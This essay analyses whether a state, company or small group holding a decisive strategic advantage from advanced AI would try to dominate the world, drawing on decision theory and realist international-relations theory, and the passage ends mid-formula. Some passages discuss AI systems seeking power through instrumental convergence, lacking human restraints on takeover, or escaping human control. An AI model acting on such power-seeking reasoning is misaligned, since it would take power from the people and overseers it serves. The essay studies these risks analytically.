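# Power-seeking motivation and decisive strategic advantage: would a capable AI-enabled actor try to dominate?

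## What decisive strategic advantage is, and why motive is in question

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and people now use it mostly in arguments about what advanced artificial intelligence could do for whoever controls it. Those arguments often distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, from superintelligence, which is far more capable than that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some writers think the first state or private group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Even if those writers are right, that group might not want to take over.

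*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual account of how a small lead would grow into world power. In this account, AI systems eventually do most AI research, so human researchers no longer set the pace and each improvement speeds up the next. This is called an intelligence explosion. Whoever reaches that point slightly ahead of its rivals then extends its lead. The leader turns its AI to military research and develops capabilities that let it disarm every rival with little loss to itself, such as massive drone swarms, cyberweapons that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or reliable missile defenses.

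Bostrom's definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote in *Against racing to AGI*, sets no minimum time for which the domination must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, uses a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates, which requires the ability to "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. A state that could beat anyone this year but would lose its edge by next year fails the stricter definition, though it might still meet Bostrom's if a year were long enough to subdue everybody.

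Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the related term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can block any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races, but if a singleton were bad, there would be no other state left to invade it, overtake it or take in its refugees. A decisive strategic advantage is one way to create a singleton, but nations could also form one by consent, and a state could hold the advantage without creating one.

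### From a lead to domination

An actor that wants good AI would have to take four more steps to rule the world: seek a lead, gain a decisive advantage from it, use that advantage against others, and succeed. It may stop or fail at any step. A government may want the best AI for its hospitals and exports without wanting to dominate anyone. Analysts at CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, see no single aim behind China's approach to AGI. A government that wins the lead may find that its rivals' missiles still deter it as much as before. It may gain a decisive advantage and leave it unused, and Bostrom himself gave reasons why human holders might do so. It may also use the advantage against others and fail to dominate them.

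Writers often merge these steps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AI race as a game in which the follower's payoff falls to about zero once the leader has an AGI that obeys it, so gaining the advantage, using it and succeeding become a single event. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds that American arguments for racing China similarly combine separate claims: that an AI able to give a superpower a decisive advantage is possible at all, that the United States could build it soon enough, that American dominance would be good for the United States, and that racing remains the best bet once China reacts. The first claim could be true without the others. Such an AI could be possible in principle but take the United States decades to build, or it could be achievable soon but not worth a race with China.

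Mateusz also doubts that great superiority is enough for success. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and did not get the governments it wanted. North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, is an even starker case. Its few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently turned away outsiders who tried to make contact. But an industrial state could quickly overrun the island. It holds back because it has little to gain and because an invasion would be seriously wrong, so the example shows a lack of motive more than a lack of power.

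In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale deliberately merges two of the steps, having the advantage and being willing to use it. He grants that Bostrom kept them separate, but thinks a method its holder would never use can hardly count as an advantage, so he includes "plausible political will" in his definition. His example is a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might consider using but a democracy would not. He is right that the same weapon gives different actors different options. But under his definition every holder of the advantage is already willing to use it, which leaves no room to ask whether a holder would. Bostrom's separation therefore works better for a question about motive.

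### Actors and motives

An AI-enabled actor is a state, company, faction or individual whose power rests largely on control of advanced AI. Governments are the obvious candidates because they command armies, but Patell and Guest observe that in the United States, companies currently seem most willing and able to build powerful AI. They expect this gap between companies and the government to matter less than it seems. The government can buy what companies make, and in 2025 it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. Foreign rivals may also assume that companies are closely tied to their government when they are not. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

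The actor can also be much smaller than a government or a company. Bostrom's 2005 essay allowed for an elite group or a single person with a decisive technological lead. A few officials or executives who controlled the strongest systems might turn them on their own country first, in an AI-enabled coup. This is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Such a group would have to work differently from a state. Pimpale points out that a state can get its way by displaying a weapon, whereas a drone swarm that an AI company has built in secret is useful only until the government finds out, so the company would have to attack to gain anything from it.

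People want power for different reasons, and three kinds of power-seeking need separate names.

- Intrinsic power-seeking is wanting power over others for its own sake. A president clings to office even though the likely successor would carry out exactly the same policies.
- Instrumental power-seeking is wanting power because it serves some other goal, such as wealth, an ideology or a safer world. A government wants authority over every foreign laboratory so that nobody can engineer a plague.
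- Defensive power-seeking is wanting dominance because a rival might otherwise get it first. It is a form of instrumental power-seeking. A cabinet that would gladly live without superintelligence pays for a crash program because it expects its enemy to start one.

All three can produce the same data centers and the same speeches, so it is often impossible to tell them apart by conduct alone. They differ in what would make them stop. Proof that the enemy has no program should satisfy the cabinet but would not satisfy the president.

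### A simple decomposition

The chance that an actor comes to dominate the world is a product of three probabilities:

P(domination) = P(option exists) × P(attempt, given the option) × P(success, given an attempt)

"Option" here means a decisive strategic advantage as judged by the people who would have to act on it. If the advantage were certain in Bostrom's sense, an attempt could hardly fail, so the last term would be 1. Real leaders would have to guess, because nobody can rehearse disarming a nuclear power. Patell and Guest write that adversaries of the United States may doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that the United States would want to use it to threaten their survival. The first two determine the chance that the option exists, and the third determines the chance of an attempt.

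Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of having the option to dominate is 0.2, the chance of an attempt is 0.1 and the chance of success is 0.5. The formula then gives a chance of domination of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. If more ambitious leaders controlled the same technology and the chance of an attempt rose to 0.8, the chance of domination would be 0.08, eight times as high.

That comparison also tests whether motive is a key factor, because it holds capability fixed, varies the motive, and checks whether the outcome changes. If almost anyone in that position would make the attempt, or almost no one would, then changing the people changes little. And if the option is very unlikely to exist, even a large difference in motive barely changes the overall chance of domination. If the chance that the option exists is 0.001 instead of 0.2, the same jump in ambition raises the chance of domination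 from 0.00005 to 0.0004.

The three probabilities are not independent, because people who want power work to create the option. Suppose the leading AI power is equally likely to be ambitious or restrained. An ambitious one has a 0.3 chance of obtaining the option and a 0.8 chance of using it if obtained. For a restrained one, both chances are 0.1. The average chance of obtaining the option is still 0.2, and the average willingness to use it is 0.45. But three quarters of the actors who obtain the option are ambitious, so the chance of an attempt given the option is 0.625. An estimate of willingness drawn from all governments or all companies would therefore be too low for the actors who obtain the option. The test for a key factor excludes this effect because it holds capability fixed, and to that extent it understates the effect of motive.

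Patell and Guest warn that rivals who expect to be crushed may launch a preventive attack, striking now to stop a competitor from becoming too strong later. A leader who seems hungry for power may therefore never get the chance to dominate. Leaders are also less likely to try if they doubt they will succeed.

### Will the option exist?

Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle to decisive strategic advantage. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman stress in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that advantage is relative, and superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it left that power unable to threaten retaliation. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Winter-Levy and Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment, explained how hard this would be. The attacker must find every submarine at the same moment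 in a noisy ocean that blocks radar, and one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers hide under netting and among decoys. Decoy warheads cost less than the interceptors that target them. Some states have arranged for retaliation even if a strike kills their leaders. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough to do terrible damage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, likewise thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them.

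Others think AI could break the stalemate. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe a possible "strategic monopoly" on power, in which AI pinpoints mobile launchers or enables a missile shield that blocks all retaliation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large enough lead in AI could undo mutual deterrence. Winter-Levy concedes part of this. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened states can adapt, and that very fast improvement could open dangerous windows of vulnerability. The case for deterrence is therefore weaker if AI advances suddenly than if it advances gradually.

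Whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on the actor's motives. It is decisive only if the actor is willing to bear the expected retaliation, and actors differ in how much they will bear. For example, a ruler prepared to lose several cities has an option that a more cautious ruler with the same weapons lacks.

A second doubt is whether a small lead would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as a scale of numbered levels. Dominating a rival at level 15 may take level 30, and a rival only one level behind may be quite safe. People who favor racing tend to assume instead that some level gives power over everyone below it. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military edge if technology spread as gradually as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

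Large leads are hard to keep. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* puts Chinese laboratories only months behind American ones, at a fraction of the cost. A follower can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation, or steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level withstands the best-resourced state attackers. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a faster intelligence explosion makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no human group holds the advantage.

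These arguments make a decisive advantage less likely but don't rule it out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, so a follower who is months behind today may not be safe then. In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could put one project far enough ahead. He acknowledged that the Industrial Revolution never put one nation that far ahead, but instead concentrated power in a few nations that kept one another in check.

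### Economic dominance that nobody planned

A country might also gain a decisive advantage over others without setting out to. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organization RAND, describes an economy in which an early lead in AI compounds until followers can no longer restore the balance. He calls this capacity "distinct from the political intent to exercise it". A firm that deploys AI to cut costs and a government that lets it reinvest the profits could together produce such an advantage without either intending to rule anyone.

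Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and measures the income gap between them on a logarithmic scale:

income gap = α × capital gap + (1 − α) × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Here α is capital's share of output, the technology gap is the difference in how good the AI systems are, and the deployment gap is the difference in how widely each economy uses them. A third gap, in computing hardware, limits deployment. The gaps can widen one another, because better AI may speed up AI research, wide use may yield data that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge narrow the gaps. If these effects are stronger, the follower catches up, but otherwise even a modest lead compounds.

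In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports 4,000 simulations with widely varied assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of them, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly capital moved, the leader ended with 100 times the follower's income and the gap still growing. AI was speeding up its own improvement in 96 percent of those cases, which took a median of about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap. In 82 runs the leader reached it without AI speeding up its own improvement, almost always by reinvesting in hardware, and the median time was 14.5 years.

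The 40 to 60 percent is a share of the assumptions Sytsma tried, not a forecast. He assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and stays under control, and he leaves out alliances and third countries. Most importantly, the model measures income, not military power, and the two can differ greatly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that North Korea resists coercion by the United States and South Korea, whose combined economies are a thousand times the size of its own.

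## Would an actor with the option use it? Arguments from decision theory

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether an actor with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. The United States did not form one when it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom listed several reasons why a human organization might hold back.

People usually value extra resources less the more they already have. Bostrom writes that an "unbounded aggregative utility function" describes them badly. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the actor wants it. If the function is aggregative and unbounded, every further unit of resources adds to the total and no amount is enough. But people seldom stake all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and states seldom risk all their territory for a ten percent chance of ten times as much.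 Both bets are fair, meaning that on average the gambler ends up with what he started with, so refusing them shows that people are cautious but not how cautious. A state that turns down a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion might still accept a thirty percent chance of the same expansion.

People also don't always choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some stop searching once they find an outcome that is good enough. Some refuse to do certain things, such as killing civilians, whatever the benefits. Others act according to a role, so a president who sees herself as the servant of a constitution may never ask what conquest would bring. Even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and Bostrom thought this uncertainty makes people hesitate before taking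 a step that is irreversible, breaks norms and has no precedent.

Conspirators must also fear one another. Bostrom imagined a group of a hundred people in which sixty seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could push out the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to uphold the existing rules. Conquest also has moral, economic, political and human drawbacks.

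Bostrom thought that an AI might lack most of these restraints. It could have a goal that no amount of resources satisfies, it might foresee the results of a takeover more clearly than people can, and a single AI has no fellow conspirators. But developers may be able to train some of these restraints into AI. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a character for AI agents that are "content with enough" and place steeply diminishing value on extra money and computing power. This caution covers only the agent's own resources. When the agent acts for a user who wants to maximize expected value, it adopts the user's attitude to risk. Such an AI might never seize power for itself, but its caution would not restrain a reckless government using it.

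Advanced AI could also weaken the restraints on the people who control it. AI advisers could reduce their uncertainty about what would follow a takeover, and AI workers and soldiers could replace people who might turn on them. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that the controllers might still fear betrayal by one another, though he thought they might by then have reliable ways to commit to an agreement. A takeover could also do less harm. He imagined a nation that could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms.

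*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to the chapter, summarizes Bostrom's conclusion as a comparison between a superintelligence and a human group. Bostrom's own wording is broader. He expected any "future power with superintelligence" to be more likely to use a large enough advantage, and his button example is about a nation. If AI removes confusion, disloyalty and cost, a human group is restrained only by what it wants and what it refuses to do.

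### How good must the odds be?

A small calculation shows how much the actor's preferences matter. An actor holds 30 units of resources. If it tries to dominate the world and wins, it will have 100. If it fails, it will have 1. It makes the attempt when the expected utility of trying is higher than the utility of staying at 30. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold to compare attitudes to risk. If u stands for utility, the actor attempts domination when

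chance of success > [u(30) − u(1)] ÷ [u(100) − u(1)]

If the actor values resources linearly, each unit counts as much as the last, and the threshold is 29/99, or about 0.29. If utility is the logarithm of resources, each doubling counts the same, so going from 1 to 2 is as good as going from 50 to 100. Since ln 1 is zero, the threshold is then ln 30 / ln 100, or about 0.74.

Two actors with the same weapons and the same estimate of their chances, but different motives, will therefore act differently if that estimate lies between 0.29 and 0.74. At 0.2 neither tries to dominate, and at 0.9 both do.

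People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and this also affects the threshold. If the linear actor counts every unit lost as two, its threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.45.

The decision also depends on how much of the prize would survive the war. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), points out that someone might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but have little use for it if they could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If the war leaves the winner with 40 units instead of 100, the threshold is 0.74 for the linear actor and 0.92 for the logarithmic one. If it leaves less than 30, neither actor will start the war at any odds.

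An organization's threshold depends on its voting rule too. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) models a two-person organization that can bet 10 units to win 10. Deciding alone, one member would need at least a 25 percent chance of winning to accept the bet, and the other would need 58 percent. The organization needs 73 percent if both must agree but only 11 percent if either can approve the bet, so the voting rule can make a group more cautious or more reckless than any of its members.

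### When success is nearly certain

Both the linear and the logarithmic actor make the attempt once the odds are good enough. Two other kinds of actor never do. One is an actor that already has all it wants. If that is 30 units, 100 are no better, so it has no reason to accept even a tiny risk.

An actor may also object to domination as such. For the logarithmic actor, rising from 30 to 100 matters as much as falling from 30 to 9. If it dislikes ruling others as much as that 70 percent loss, no chance of success is high enough to make it try. An objection half as strong only raises the chance of success it requires from 0.74 to 0.85. Deterring the linear actor would take a much stronger objection, because it stands to gain 70 units, more than twice what it has.

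In a later essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith separates these motives for an AI that could seize power. He illustrates them with an employee who could steal ten million dollars by hacking her company's payment system, with about an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job and salary, how much she wants the money if she must spend the rest of her life in hiding, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught.

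If success becomes nearly certain, fear of failure no longer deters the actor. Carlsmith adds that objections to particular methods also matter much less, because an actor with many easy ways to win can choose one it does not mind. A government that would never bomb a city might be willing to disable a rival's missiles with a cyberattack. Its scruples restrain it only if it also objects to the result, which is that foreign peoples lose their self-rule. Otherwise, even a weak preference for ruling the world is enough to motivate it to take over.

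The motives that hold a state back therefore depend on its odds of winning. A cautious but greedy state will hold back when the outcome is in doubt but attack when victory is nearly certain. At that point, only a state that is content with what it has or objects to ruling others will still hold back.

### Are modest motives enough?

A leader may want to dominate the world without being unusually greedy or cruel, because power helps with almost any goal. A government that wanted to end deforestation, spread a religion or cure every disease could do so more easily if nobody could stop it. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different aims are likely to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and better technology, because those things are useful for so many goals. He and others developed the idea mainly for AI, but it has an older human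 counterpart. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* recounts that the philosopher John Rawls described "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. These goods include health, freedom of thought and wealth, and a person can have most of them without ruling anybody.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the case for convergence more precisely. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, no position is better than absolute power, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without power and for cases where seeking power would sacrifice much of what the agent values. He also thinks the argument has little predictive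 value in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and seeking more is risky. But a decisive strategic advantage would make nearly absolute power attainable, so the argument is strongest for an actor who could gain one.

Tarsney also shows that agents may want different kinds of power. An agent that is easy to please finds most outcomes nearly ideal and mainly wants the power to prevent a few terrible ones, while one that is hard to please finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants the power to bring about the few it prizes. By analogy, a contented democracy might want the power to stop an invasion or a plague, while a revolutionary regime might want to remake every society on Earth. Both have instrumental reasons to seek power, but the democracy can get what it wants with far less than world domination.

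David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people often don't pursue what would be useful to them. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He says advocates of instrumental convergence tend to treat three claims as one. The first is that power is useful for many goals, the second is that many agents will therefore pursue it, and the third is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still try to rule the world. He thinks so few try partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

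Thorstad argues against the belief that AI systems will seek power, but his examples are of humans. They work best against the idea that any normal person would take over the world if given the option, and are less reassuring about leaders. He offers no evidence on how common the distaste for domination is, and the people who get the option will probably be more ambitious than average. Unlike a bank robber, who knows he is a criminal, a head of state can also tell herself that she is protecting her country.

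Tarsney accepts that an agent's aversion to seeking power might outweigh all the benefits. But he thinks that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion, so agents would still lean toward power on balance. This reply is weaker for humans, because we know a good deal about their preferences.

Carlsmith's 2024 essay suggests that even a very modest motive can be enough for someone to seek domination. Suppose a man wants to spend the next week with his family and to make one paperclip. Ruling the world would let him check repeatedly that the paperclip exists, but he stays home because taking over would require a month-long campaign away from his family. A goal that small can justify a takeover only if the takeover requires almost no sacrifice. Human leaders would probably always have to sacrifice more than that, since they would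 give up time and peace of mind and then have to govern billions of people who did not choose them. Instrumental convergence therefore makes an attempt likely if victory is nearly certain and requires little sacrifice, and the leaders want something that only domination can give them.

### Would abundance reduce the temptation?

Advanced AI might also make everyone so rich that an actor would gain little from dominating the world. Eric Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, calls such futures "Paretotopian", after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If two rivals divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only at the other's expense. But if the stock is about to grow a thousandfold, each will be enormously better off with half of it, and the difference between 50 and 90 percent looks small to them today. They could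 lose everything by fighting over that difference. Drexler made the same case in a 2018 talk, arguing that cooperation was the safer way to become better off.

The earlier calculation can test this. Suppose AI makes everyone a hundred times richer, so the actor has 3,000 units and would have 10,000 if it won, but failure would still leave it with 1. The logarithmic threshold rises from 0.74 to 0.87, which seems to support Drexler, but the linear threshold barely changes.

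But the logarithmic threshold rises only because the actor would lose more if it failed. Winning is worth just as much to it as before, since going from 3,000 to 10,000 multiplies its resources by the same factor as going from 30 to 100. If a failed attempt left it with 100 units instead of 1, so that even losers were a hundred times richer, the threshold would return to 0.74. Abundance therefore restrains this actor only if a failed bid for domination would take that abundance away.

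Drexler concedes in a footnote that a simple logarithmic function does not produce the effect he describes, but he thinks that function is wrong about people. Someone who lives on 100,000 dollars a year would care a great deal about getting 200,000, but much less about whether a windfall was 100 million or 200 million. This suggests that utility levels off faster than a logarithm does. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* gives its AI agents a utility function with that property, u(x) = −exp(−αx), where α sets how quickly extra resources stop mattering. Utility under this function has a ceiling, however much wealth the agent has. With α at 0.01 per unit, the thresholds compare as follows.

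| How the actor values resources | Threshold with 30 now and 100 after winning | Threshold with 3,000 now and 10,000 after winning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Exponential, with a ceiling | 0.40 | above 0.999 |

When both are poor, the actor whose utility has a ceiling is more willing to try to dominate than the actor with logarithmic utility. Once rich, the actor with the ceiling would refuse to try unless the chance of failure were less than about one in ten trillion. So Drexler's argument is very strong for actors whose wants can be met, but weak for those who always want more.

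The argument from abundance also assumes that the actor wants resources for what they can buy. Bostrom observed that people gather far more than they need largely for status and influence, which are relative. An actor that cares about its share of the world still has much to gain by raising that share from 30 to 100 percent, however rich everyone becomes. Drexler accepts that the pursuit of status limits his argument, though he thinks abundance would soften it, and writes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". Abundance may therefore satisfy a government that wants prosperity but leave an actor that wants power for its own sake as dangerous as before.

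Drexler's argument requires leaders to foresee the abundance and treat it as one large decision. If growth arrives in small steps, each step may look like an ordinary contest for advantage. It also requires them to expect to receive their share without seizing it, which is hard if they mistrust their rivals.

### Dominating the world to save it

An actor might also want to dominate for everyone's sake. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom hypothesized that technology may eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A few people among billions would have used one, and ordinary police could not have stopped them all. Bostrom warned that surveillance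 strong enough to prevent such attacks could also serve a tyrant. But a government that believed the hypothesis and held a decisive advantage might conclude that it had a duty to use that advantage.

Fear of catastrophe makes an attempt more attractive even to a selfish actor. Suppose the logarithmic actor with 30 units thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe will leave it with 1 unit if nobody takes control, and that its victory would remove the danger. Its threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.59, or to 0.37 if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent.

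Unlike a selfish actor, a benevolent one gains nothing by moving resources from others to itself. It cares only whether the world survives in good condition. If a failed attempt would itself be a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, it should act only if its chance of success is greater than the chance that the world would survive in good condition without it. If the danger from not acting is 20 percent, it needs a chance of success above 80 percent, so it is more cautious than the selfish actor. If one in four successful attempts would also end in a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, no chance of success is high enough to justify acting.

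If failure would be harmless, even a poor chance of success might justify a benevolent actor's attempt to dominate. The case for trying depends on how dangerous the world is, how much harm failure would do, and how well the actor would rule. The actor estimates all three itself, and people are poor judges of their own fitness to rule. If several actors could each act alone, the one with the darkest view of the world and the highest opinion of itself is likely to act first, even if all of them mean well.

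A benevolent actor may also be able to prevent the catastrophe without ruling anyone. In his essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo thought that a human project with an obedient AI and a decisive advantage might decline to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. A government that objected to the ban would still lose some self-rule, but it would keep its territory, its laws and its say over everything else.

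## Can fear alone produce a bid for dominance? Arguments from international relations

Scholars of international relations have long disputed how far fear of one another, rather than ambition, drives what states do. If fear is enough to produce a bid for dominance, peaceful leaders would make the same bid as ambitious ones, so it matters little who governs the country that leads in AI. Motive still matters a great deal if fear grows only when someone is, or seems, ambitious.

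### Do states respond to capability or to intention?

Most of the disputants are realists, who start from the fact that no world government protects states from one another, so each must look after itself. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer concluded, more bleakly than the others, that a state that wants to survive should gather as much power as it can, whether or not its leaders enjoy having it. His reasons were that states can't be sure of one another's intentions, even when they can count one another's weapons, and that a friendly government may give way to a hostile one. He still thought it nearly impossible for any state to rule the world, because armies have trouble conquering across oceans, but he made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority. A decisive strategic advantage would be that kind of exception, so by his reasoning even a peaceful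 government should obtain one if it could.

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), held that states seek enough power to be safe rather than as much as possible. A state that grows too strong frightens the others into arming and forming alliances against it, so it may be safer if it holds back. Charles Glaser, who shares this view, adds that a state that limits its offensive weapons gives its rivals some evidence that it wants only security, because a greedy state would be reluctant to do so.

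Waltz's reason for restraint, fear of a hostile alliance, may keep a state from seeking a decisive advantage. It no longer applies once the state has that advantage, because the state could then defeat the whole alliance. Glaser's reason still applies at that point. A state that wants only security, and knows that its rivals want only security too, gains nothing by ruling them.

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats, not to power alone. How threatening a state looks depends on its strength, its distance, its offensive weapons and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps explain why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. If Walt is right, two countries with the same lead in AI could meet very different levels of resistance.

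Randall Schweller went further in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*, arguing that if every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. For states to be afraid, at least one must be greedy, or others must at least suspect that it is. Some states, such as Nazi Germany, really have been greedy. Defensive power-seeking therefore depends on motive too, although the motive may be another state's and may be imagined.

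Writers on the AI race mostly agree with Waltz. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman report that people who want the United States to race say it must do so to protect itself, "not out of a pursuit of expansion or hegemony". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang attribute competition between states to the need for safety rather than a "desire for dominance". Neither paper offers evidence that governments think this way. Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume it so that they can argue from the same premises as supporters of a race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang state it as fact.

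### How peaceful governments end up racing

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. They respond in kind, and everyone ends up worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defense and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

AI does badly on the second count, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. A government that builds a data center to design medicines can't easily prove that it won't also design weapons there.

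Suppose two governments have no wish to rule each other. One worries that the other might, and starts a large AI project to protect itself. The second sees the project, can't tell whether it is meant for defense or domination, and starts its own. The first takes this new project as proof that it was right to worry, and both are now seeking an advantage that neither wanted.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives a numerical example. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of it. If it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If the American government considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence even if it has no wish to rule, because 10 percent is less than 20.

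The result depends on two judgments that fear alone does not settle. The first is the 20 percent probability. If an agreement with inspections cut it to 5 percent, the same government would stop. The second is that Chinese dominance is as bad as human extinction. Suppose instead that the government considers extinction three times as bad and thinks China would be as likely as the United States to lose control. If Chinese dominance counts as a loss of 1, building has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.24, so the government would wait.

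Fear can lead a government not only to race for the advantage but also to use it. Suppose the leading government would lose 100 units if its rival caught up and dominated it. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will catch up and a 20 percent chance that the rival would then be hostile, so its expected loss from waiting is 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10. If it would lose 30 units by disarming the rival, it waits. If new weapons reduce that loss to 5, it strikes. The rival would later try to rebuild, probably with more hatred than before, so the leader would have to supervise it indefinitely and would end up ruling it, even if it had never wanted to rule anyone.

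Fear alone can therefore produce a bid for dominance, especially if the leader expects to lose its lead soon and would lose little by attacking. In this example, the leader holds back only if it thinks the chance of hostility is below 10 percent, which requires a lot of trust in a rival. In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when the AI race might tempt states to attack. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

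### Why promises fail when power is shifting

The leader could promise to leave its rival alone, but the rival may not believe the promise because the leader will later gain by breaking it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain this commitment problem.

Suppose two states must share 100 units. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 in the fighting, so each expects to end up with 40. One of them will soon have a decisive advantage. It offers to keep 55 units and give the other state 45, which is better for both than war. But once it has the advantage, it can take 95 and leave 5. The other state foresees this and fights now. Giving the other state territory in advance would not help, because the stronger state could take it back.

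War breaks out here even though neither side is mistaken about the other. But the example assumes the stronger state wants the extra 40 units. If both sides knew it was content with 55, its promise would be credible and they would have no reason to fight. A shift in power is dangerous only if the rising state will probably want to exploit it.

### When the rival strikes first

The weaker state's decision shows how capability and motive work together. Suppose a rival of the leading AI power expects a loss of 100 if the leader dominates it, and a preventive attack that removes the danger would cost it 30. It attacks when

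100 × P(advantage) × P(hostile intent) > 30

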